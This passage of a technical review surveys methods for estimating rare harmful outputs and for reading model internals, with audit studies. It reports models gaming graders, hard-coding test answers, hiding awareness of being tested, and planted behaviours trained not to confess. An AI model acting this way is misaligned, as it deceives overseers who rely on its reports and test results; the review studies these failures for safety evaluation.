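Let $Q(n)$ be the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Then $S(Q) = 1/n$, and substituting this gives $-\ln n = aQ + b$, or

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

(The published formula has the wrong sign in front of $b$.) Converting the score back into a probability gives

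$$-\ln p(n) = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}$$

This is a power law, like the scaling laws for training loss. Because $a$ is negative, $-\ln p$ shrinks as the number of queries grows, so the highest elicitation probability rises.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability $p$ above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a $p$ above 0.1%. Between these two thresholds, $-\ln p$ falls from 9.21 to 6.91, or by a quarter. The power law predicts that it will fall by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in rarity.

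| Number of queries | $-\ln p$ | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

The same curve yields two other forecasts. One is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen limit, such as 50%. The other is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of $n$ queries once:

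$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

This chance can be high even if no single query is risky. With 100,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of 0.001%, it is again 63%.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely several Claude models were to answer each query with one particular harmful sentence. In 86% of cases, forecasts made from 900 queries were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability among 90,000 queries. Across all the models and test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close.

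Some of the Gumbel method's forecasts were far off, and the average error over all settings was a factor of about 50. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores was worse, with an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

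A model can phrase harmful help in many ways, so one fixed sentence represents it only crudely. The team therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers per query and checking them for a keyword that indicated harmful help. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

Another experiment used multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's weights elsewhere, under 100,000 different system prompts. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was wrong by 5 percentage points on average. Developers need a forecast when no system prompt in the test has pushed this probability above 50%. In those cases, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell curve forecast.

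These forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones. An attacker who adapts to the model's refusals breaks that assumption, and ordinary users may break it too when they find new uses for the model. Jones and colleagues extrapolated to at most about 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, but nobody can check that before release.

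### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

Jones and colleagues mostly relied on a fixed sentence because sampling thousands of answers to every query is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the probability of rare events. They sample replies from a less safe variant of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the difference:

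$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(x_i)}{V(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the variant's replies. $P(x_i)$ is the probability that the original model would write exactly that reply, and $V(x_i)$ is the probability that the variant would. The grader sets $h(x_i)$ to 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other.

For example, suppose 100 of 500 replies from the variant are harmful. For 50 of them the ratio $P/V$ is 0.0006, and for the other 50 it is 0.0004. The ratios add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an elicitation probability of 0.0001, or one in 10,000. With 500 replies from the original model, the chance of seeing at least one harmful reply would be only about 5%.

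In experiments, importance sampling matched the results of 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The gain is much smaller than the example suggests because real ratios vary widely, and a few replies with large ratios can dominate the sum. The method also worked for flattery and false statements in answers to harmless but leading questions, and it helped most where the unwanted answers were rarest.

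The method works only if the variant fails in the same ways as the original. If the original gives a kind of harmful reply that the variant rarely gives, a small sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. The researchers could check their estimates only against 10,000 direct samples, which reveal little about probabilities far below one in 10,000. The method also requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models.

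### How much the wording matters

Because their estimates took little compute, Angell and colleagues could check how much an elicitation probability depends on the wording of a request. They had the language model Grok-3 rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model under test. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude.

Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when asked how to spread xenophobic beliefs "most potently". For Qwen2.5-7B, the same change raised the chance from 0.02% to 45%. These are the worst of 25 versions, so a typical rewording would raise the chance less. But a test that uses one wording per topic can greatly underestimate the risk.

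A developer can allow for this by measuring many wordings and treating the results as a distribution. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

If 99.9% of test queries are below the limit, a thousand new ones have a 63% chance of including at least one above it. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test because both groups contained versions of the same 309 requests, while real users would also ask about new topics.

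### Estimating rare behaviour without access to the model's weights

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., September 2026) introduced RareTrap, a method that needs only a model's prompts and replies. The paper used it to estimate how often a model writes an extremely long reply, which wastes computing time and money.

RareTrap turns a list of 200 random numbers into a prompt of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a separate open model. It sends 1,000 such prompts to the model under test and keeps the tenth with the longest replies. Small random changes to the numbers behind these prompts then produce a new set of 1,000 whose replies are all at least as long as the cut-off. The program repeats this until enough replies reach the target length. Each round makes the event ten times rarer, so after $r$ rounds the estimate is

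$$\hat{p} = 0.1^{r} \times \frac{m}{1000}$$

where $m$ is the number of replies in the last set that reach the target.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cut-off rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. About a third of the last set reached the target of 20,000 tokens, which gives a probability of about 0.03%. This took 3,700 queries. Direct sampling with the same number of queries would be expected to find only one such reply. GPT-5.4, at its highest effort setting, reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts. In nearly all these cases, its hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance and the user would have received no answer.

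These estimates don't forecast what users will see, because the program chooses tokens without regard to whether they make sense together, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude. Building the prompts from a different model's vocabulary changed some estimates a hundredfold, so Eshra and colleagues recommend comparing models only on the same set of prompts. They tested reply length and, on open models, repetition, but not harmful content. Harmful content would probably be harder to test, because the method needs a score that rises gradually, and a flat refusal doesn't show how close the model came to complying.

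## Reading what happens inside the model

Counting failures shows how often a model misbehaves but not why. To find out why, researchers study its activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer and token. Their main tools differ in what they take in and what they produce:

| Tool | Input | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | An activation | A score for one chosen property | The model may not use what the probe detects |
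| Sparse autoencoder | An activation | A short list of features | Some of the activation is lost, and labels can mislead |
| Attribution graph | A prompt and the model's next token | A diagram of the steps between them | It describes an approximation of the model |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer in words | The oracle may work out or guess the answer itself |
| Natural language autoencoder | An activation | A description in words | Many details are false |

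### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that looks for one property, such as whether a statement is true. To build one, researchers run labelled examples through the model, record an activation for each, and fit a weight for every number in the activation. The probe's estimate is

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. The product $w \cdot h$ multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. For a toy activation of (2, −1), weights of (0.5, −1) and $b = -1$, the sum is 1 and the probability is 73%.

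A probe takes very little compute to run, so developers also use them to filter live traffic. But someone has to decide in advance which property to look for, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out, so a probe will not reveal a problem that nobody has thought of.

A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information. Activations contain a lot of information that never affects the output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that probes could detect a property well above chance even when it was random noise, unrelated to the task the model had learned. To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

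### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in an activation rarely mean anything by themselves. Models seem to represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, so the concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. Its first half gives each feature in a large dictionary a strength $f_i$, which is zero for most features. Its second half multiplies each feature's direction $d_i$ by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. In the classic version, training minimises

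$$\Big\lVert h - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes the network to use only a few of them. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose an activation has three numbers and the dictionary has four features:

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| Texas | (1, 0, 0) |
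| City | (0, 1, 0) |
| Dallas | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| Capital | (0, 0, 1) |

The activation (1.8, 2.4, 1) equals both 3 × Dallas + 1 × capital and 1.8 × Texas + 2.4 × city + 1 × capital. Training favours the first version because its strengths add up to 4, compared with 5.2 for the second. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and real dictionaries have thousands to millions of features.

In this example, a researcher who searched for the Texas feature would find nothing, because the narrower Dallas feature has absorbed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists absorption among the method's known failures, along with duplicate features and features that change when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start.

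Training doesn't name the features, so a person or another model looks at the texts in which a feature is most active and proposes a label. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a label can predict when a feature is active but describe only something that tends to accompany the feature.

Even so, sparse autoencoders give researchers a way to take a probe apart. Since a probe's score is a weighted sum, it splits approximately into one contribution per feature:

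$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i \, (w \cdot d_i)$$

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this for a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. They instructed the model to answer factual questions falsely, then ranked the features by their alignment with the probe, $w \cdot d_i$, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

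The team then subtracted features from the activation and let the model finish its answer. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap was smaller when the team ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half (12.2% versus 8.5%).

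*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.2 1B, removing features that contributed only to the probe never changed the model's top prediction, while removing those that contributed only to the output always did. An accurate probe can therefore be good at detecting a problem but a poor guide to what to change in the model.

### Attribution graphs

A list of features shows what an activation contains at one point, but not how the model gets from a question to an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced such paths in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method has five steps:

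1. Train a more readable substitute for the parts of the model that process each token separately. The substitute has 30 million features, few of them active at once.
2. Run a prompt through it, copying the original model's attention patterns and adding a correction wherever the substitute gets an activation wrong.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token, and draw the strongest links as a graph.
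4. Label the features and group related ones by hand.
5. Strengthen or suppress a group in the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

For example, the team asked the model to complete a sentence with the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

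Researchers used the same method to study how Haiku decides whether it knows a name. When Haiku was continuing the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball", the kind of guess that pretraining encourages. As a chat assistant, it replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

The graph for this reply contains "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in any chat. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress both the "can't answer" features and the unfamiliar-name features, and the model outputs "Basketball".

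The interventions mostly fit this account. Strengthening the "known answer" features made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, such as chess. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

The model can give a false answer when it recognises a name but lacks the fact asked for. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

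This is a plausible explanation for some invented references. A familiar author's name is enough to suppress the refusal, even if the model can't recall any of that author's titles. The model then starts to answer and produces a likely title. The bound that Kalai and colleagues derived for facts seen only once does not cover these cases.

But the explanation is incomplete. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The graphs also describe the substitute, which may reach the same output differently from the original. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published the successes. Understanding a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the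 thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

### Activation oracles

Reading an activation is much quicker if another model can describe it in words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, usually those of the model it was copied from. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question such as "Is this statement true?" At each placeholder, they add the activation $v$ to the oracle's own early activation $h$, after scaling it to the same length:

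$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The oracle is trained on about a million examples of three tasks. It answers questions about a system prompt it is not shown, answers yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicts the words before or after the point where the activation was taken.

The team then tested the oracle on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, though it had never trained on activations from fine-tuned models.

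An oracle can also report conclusions that the model has not reached. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several details about a user but has not concluded that the user is Irish. An oracle could draw that conclusion itself and report it as the model's. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a related problem in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from an activation and answers from that text. The question can also prompt the oracle to make a plausible guess. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model had worked it out.

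### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool that needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study:

- The activation verbalizer receives an activation in place of a token and writes a description of it, usually four or five short paragraphs.
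- The activation reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

If the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ is close to the original $h$, the description must contain much of the information in $h$. The team measures this as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many texts. A reconstructor that always returned $\bar{h}$ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

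An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because its input contains an activation where there would normally be a token. The team therefore first trains both copies on summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5, which raises the score to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the summaries. The finished versions for three Claude models scored 0.6–0.8.

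### What they found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the new tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, partly to investigate why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The tool's descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when "champagne" replaced it.

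Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in five conversations, each with a different language. They suspected faulty fine-tuning examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

The auditors also examined why Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. They gave it a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on its own answer, and an attribution graph supported this explanation. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the team did not interpret them as a plan to deceive.

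The most important finding for safety testing concerns cases where the model recognizes a test without saying so, which a search of its written reasoning would miss. The team took 50 random tokens from each response by Opus 4.6, generated a description for each token, and had a grader model look for references to a test. One description with such a reference was enough to flag the whole transcript. Two of the researchers checked the grader on 186 descriptions and agreed with it 97% of the time.

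More than 5% of transcripts were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% for a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding.

One flagged description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript, so a grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. Real conversations are therefore an essential comparison. The method flagged less than 1% of conversations from Claude.ai and two of 50 from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, both of which were about designing evaluations.

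The rates do not measure how often the model recognises a test, so the team recommends using them only to compare evaluations or conditions. In one evaluation, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it a chance to attempt blackmail. The model wrote about its suspicions more often than they appeared in the descriptions. The team thinks this is because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long.

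### How the team checked its findings

Nobody can directly observe whether a model recognises a test, so the team changed things that should make recognition more or less likely. They computed a direction from the difference in activations between a prompt that mentions testing and a similar one that does not. Adding this direction to the model's activations raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were within the noise.

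Šekrst and Geld object that these checks do not show that the model believes it is being tested, because an activation that represents an artificial-looking prompt or the format of a benchmark would respond in the same way. This is a fair objection to the word "belief", but either explanation gives developers a reason to be cautious about the test results.

Researchers can also check a description by editing it. The team asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. The team then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference to the model's activation at that token made the model choose odd numbers more often. The description therefore captured something that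 affects the model's choice. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear through Anthropic's public interface.

Later audits have found more unspoken reasoning about graders. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader, though the model's output never mentioned this. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers found more such cases while training Claude Opus 4.8.

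### Why a fluent description can be false

The descriptions are fluent because the verbalizer learned from well-written summaries and is penalised for moving away from them. Training does not directly reward truth. A description only has to contain enough information to rebuild the activation, and training does not penalise a false detail that the reconstructor ignores. For a text about Korean historical records, one description got the subject right but named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned.

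*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested how much such details matter, using a natural language autoencoder that Anthropic had released for the open model Qwen 2.5 7B. Replacing one specific claim with a false one made the reconstruction noticeably worse for only about 2% of claims. This is a lower bound, because the test often misses claims that matter. Paraphrasing a whole description did little harm, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction, which suggests that the reconstructor relies mainly on the gist.

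Most of the details are in fact unreliable. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked all four of the autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Depending on the model, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims. Yet a judge model that saw only the descriptions answered 79–86% of classification questions about the texts correctly, so the descriptions are informative as well as unreliable. (An unsupported claim is not always wrong about the activation, which can also represent things the text does not contain, such as a rhyme the model is about to use.)

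It is unclear whether more training makes unsupported claims more common. When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders for three open models, these claims increased as reconstruction improved. Anthropic's team found that the rate stayed roughly constant for its Claude models. It also found that broad themes are true more often than specific details, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens are more reliable. Its auditors therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means. But the team could test these patterns only on claims about the text, not on claims about the model's reasoning.

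A description can also leave out what an auditor most needs to know. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood tried to sway two open models' answers to survey questions by adding a user's opinion, a supposed majority view or a run of earlier answers. A simple classifier could identify the model's answer from the descriptions, with an AUROC of at least 0.98, but could barely detect whether the added text had changed that answer (0.58–0.60, where guessing gives 0.5). For the majority view, a linear probe on one model's activations detected the change with an AUROC of 0.86, so the activations contained information that the descriptions left out.

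Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final stage of training on Qwen3-8B, in which a judge model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that long training on reconstruction alone can make the descriptions less useful to auditors. For instance, while the reconstruction score kept rising, the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem the model had solved without written working.

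Describing the activations at every token becomes impractical for auditors when a transcript is longer than about 10,000 tokens, because each description takes up to about 500 tokens. Averaging the activations over a stretch of text reduces the number of descriptions needed. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, averaging helped reveal invented facts that ran through a whole passage, but it hid a secret word that showed up at only a few tokens.

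## Testing whether explanations predict behaviour

A fluent explanation can be false, so researchers need to check it. One way is to use it to predict what the model will do in new cases. The explanation is useful if those predictions are better than the ones someone could make by questioning the model alone. For example, if misleading variable names cause a model's coding mistake, renaming the variables should remove it.

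Questioning a model takes little effort and requires no access to its activations, so a tool that reads activations must outperform questioning to justify the extra work. Most of these tools have not done so in the tests published so far.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

By 2025 interpretability researchers had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether they helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to the open model Gemma 2 9B. The team trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and evaluated them on other datasets with jailbreaks not seen in training. They expected a classifier that used only a few features to do best on the new data, because it would have less room to learn irrelevant patterns.

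Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the whole activation did better, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. Classifiers that used a single feature could not fit the training examples. Classifiers that used about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new data. One reason is that the autoencoder loses information. A probe trained on its reconstructions scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new data than one trained on the original activations.

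After this and similar results elsewhere, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It did find the autoencoders useful in one way, for spotting flaws in training data. A feature that responded to question marks revealed that only the harmless training examples contained questions, a difference the probe could have relied on. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could detect such flaws about as well.

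Sam Marks of Anthropic objected that the experiment tested the wrong thing, because even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce a better classifier. A classifier that uses few concepts does not necessarily perform better on new data. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the decision was based on several failed applications, and that such a large gap suggested the autoencoders had not found the right concepts.

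Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the failures of sparse autoencoders all involve concepts researchers could already name. A probe is enough for those, but a sparse autoencoder can list candidate concepts when nobody knows what to look for.

Later work cast doubt on how researchers judge these lists. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to their random starting values. These did almost as well as normal autoencoders on standard measures: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well labels fit the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four designs explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7–9% of the features, while the fourth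 found 43%.

Good scores therefore do not show that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses. Individual features can still be meaningful, as Vetter and colleagues showed in their steering experiments.

### Finding behaviours that researchers planted

Researchers can test the claim that internal tools are good at finding unknown problems by hiding a problem in a model and asking an investigator to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. One version of the model flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invents citations about AI safety.

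The team planted each behaviour in two ways. It trained some models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had behaved that way. Many of the models then revealed the behaviour when asked, so the team used two methods to train them not to. The milder method used rewritten answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the stronger one also penalised the original answers that did. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them, this produced 56 models.

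The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one extra tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour. The team ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool. With chat alone it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The average effect of adding one of five internal tools depended on how the model had been trained:

| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
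|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | Roughly flat, at about 34% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

The best tools did not need access to activations. They had a second model write many varied prompts and returned all the target model's answers to the investigator agent. The success rate was 58.0% when the prompts were plain text for the target model to continue, without the usual chat format, 53.2% when the target model had to write the user's next message, and 51.6% when the tool supplied the first words of the target model's answer. Without the second model, the same three techniques did no better than chat, partly because the agent used them poorly.

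The 58.0% is partly due to how the team planted the behaviours. Having models continue plain text worked in more than 80% of runs on those trained on documents, as expected, since it leads them to write more text like those documents. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and strongly trained not to confess, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average, but they sometimes revealed something unexpected. One model expressed scepticism towards AI regulation only when the user discussed specific laws. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. This supports Peng and colleagues' argument, though activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs and two of the prompt-writing tools in 15.

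An agent may fail to use a good clue from a tool. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. Its features pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have followed up the clue, so some of the tools could be better than these results suggest.

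### When the model's own explanation is missing or false

If a model reveals its reasons when asked in the right way, a tool that examines its internals may get credit for findings that researchers could also have obtained by asking better questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) control for this by deciding in advance whether the model explains itself truthfully.

They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. A third of the copies learned to state their true rule, a third learned to state a false rule about other facts, and a third had no training in explanation. A predictor built from two GPT models saw ten decisions, sometimes with one extra source of information, and had to predict 90 more. These are the percentages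 it got right:

| Extra information | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model for an explanation worked best when the explanation was true. When the explanation was missing or false, gradient-based methods helped by about 3 to 5 points. A gradient measures how much the decision would change if the model's representation of a fact changed slightly, and relevance patching refines this measurement. Circuit tracing, which produces attribution graphs, gave no reliable benefit.

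Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to what the tools measure. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only about 0.1% of the variation in the sparse autoencoder's. Several other tools' scores depended mostly on which fact was being examined, which the predictor could already read in the prompt.

The team also proves a limit on how much any tool can help. Let $Y$ be the model's decision on a new input $X$, $D$ the example decisions, $V$ the model's explanation and $W$ the tool's output. Adding $W$ can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

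$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount that $W$ reveals about $Y$ to someone who already knows the rest. If the tool only repeats what is in the examples and the explanation, $I$ is zero and so is the gain.

Pando's models are tiny and their inputs are neatly labelled, which should make the task easier than auditing a real model. But when the model had no training in explanation, every method scored between 57% and 61% on rules with four facts. The team also had Claude Code, a coding agent, spend about 25 hours trying to improve the predictor, but after 78 experiments the predictor was only 1 or 2 points better than relevance patching.

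### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy for internal tools to detect, because narrow fine-tuning often leaves concepts in the activations that are unrelated to the prompt. For instance, an auditor trying to find a model's secret word can look for a concept that is active but appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of an ordinary mistake is more often in the prompt itself, so it does not stand out in this way.

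Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, therefore looked for odd behaviour in ordinary models, mostly using real user prompts from WildChat. Their method, called CHIVE, has four steps:

1. Sample 30 answers to each prompt.
2. Have a Claude model read them and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, sample new answers each time, and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
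4. Have a judge model check whether these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program with the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, for example as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only one of 30 answers. With "upper" and "lower", it still made the error 57% of the time, which suggests names implying a range mislead the model.

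The team turned such experiments into a prediction test. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the chance that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. The true answer was yes if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points and no if it changed it by at most 15. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, Claude's AUROC was 0.814 from the conversation alone, 0.810 with an activation oracle, 0.808 with a natural language autoencoder and 0.812 with a sparse autoencoder.

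None of the tools helped GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro make better predictions either. Gemini did much worse with the natural language autoencoder, and its score fell from 0.793 to 0.654. The result is more convincing because the team includes people who developed two of the three tools.

The tools changed individual predictions, sometimes for the better, but their output rarely linked a cause to its effect. Among 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for only three. The descriptions often led Opus to predict that an edit would have no effect, which helped on edits that had none about as much as it hurt on the others.

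Auditors might still use the tools to suggest causes and then check them by other means. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether suggesting causes requires such a tool. They used four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had revealed the cause of a behaviour, including the English prompt that Claude answered in Russian. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Four cases are not many, but a developer could easily ask a model for guesses before examining activations.

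The prediction test is limited to behaviour that an edit to the prompt can change, and anyone with access to the model could try the edit instead. Internal tools matter most where no such check exists, such as when deciding whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. The study also excluded methods that alter activations, because these come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to guess. Its results are discouraging for the harder cases, but not conclusive.

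### Finding the words responsible

Developers who can run a model as often as they like can search the prompt for the cause of an unwanted output. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) automate this search in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*. They define an explanation as a set of words whose removal brings the rate of the unwanted output below a chosen threshold, when removing only some of those words would not. Their program replaces each word in turn with underscores, samples new outputs and has a classifier label them. If more explanations are needed, it then tries combinations of words.

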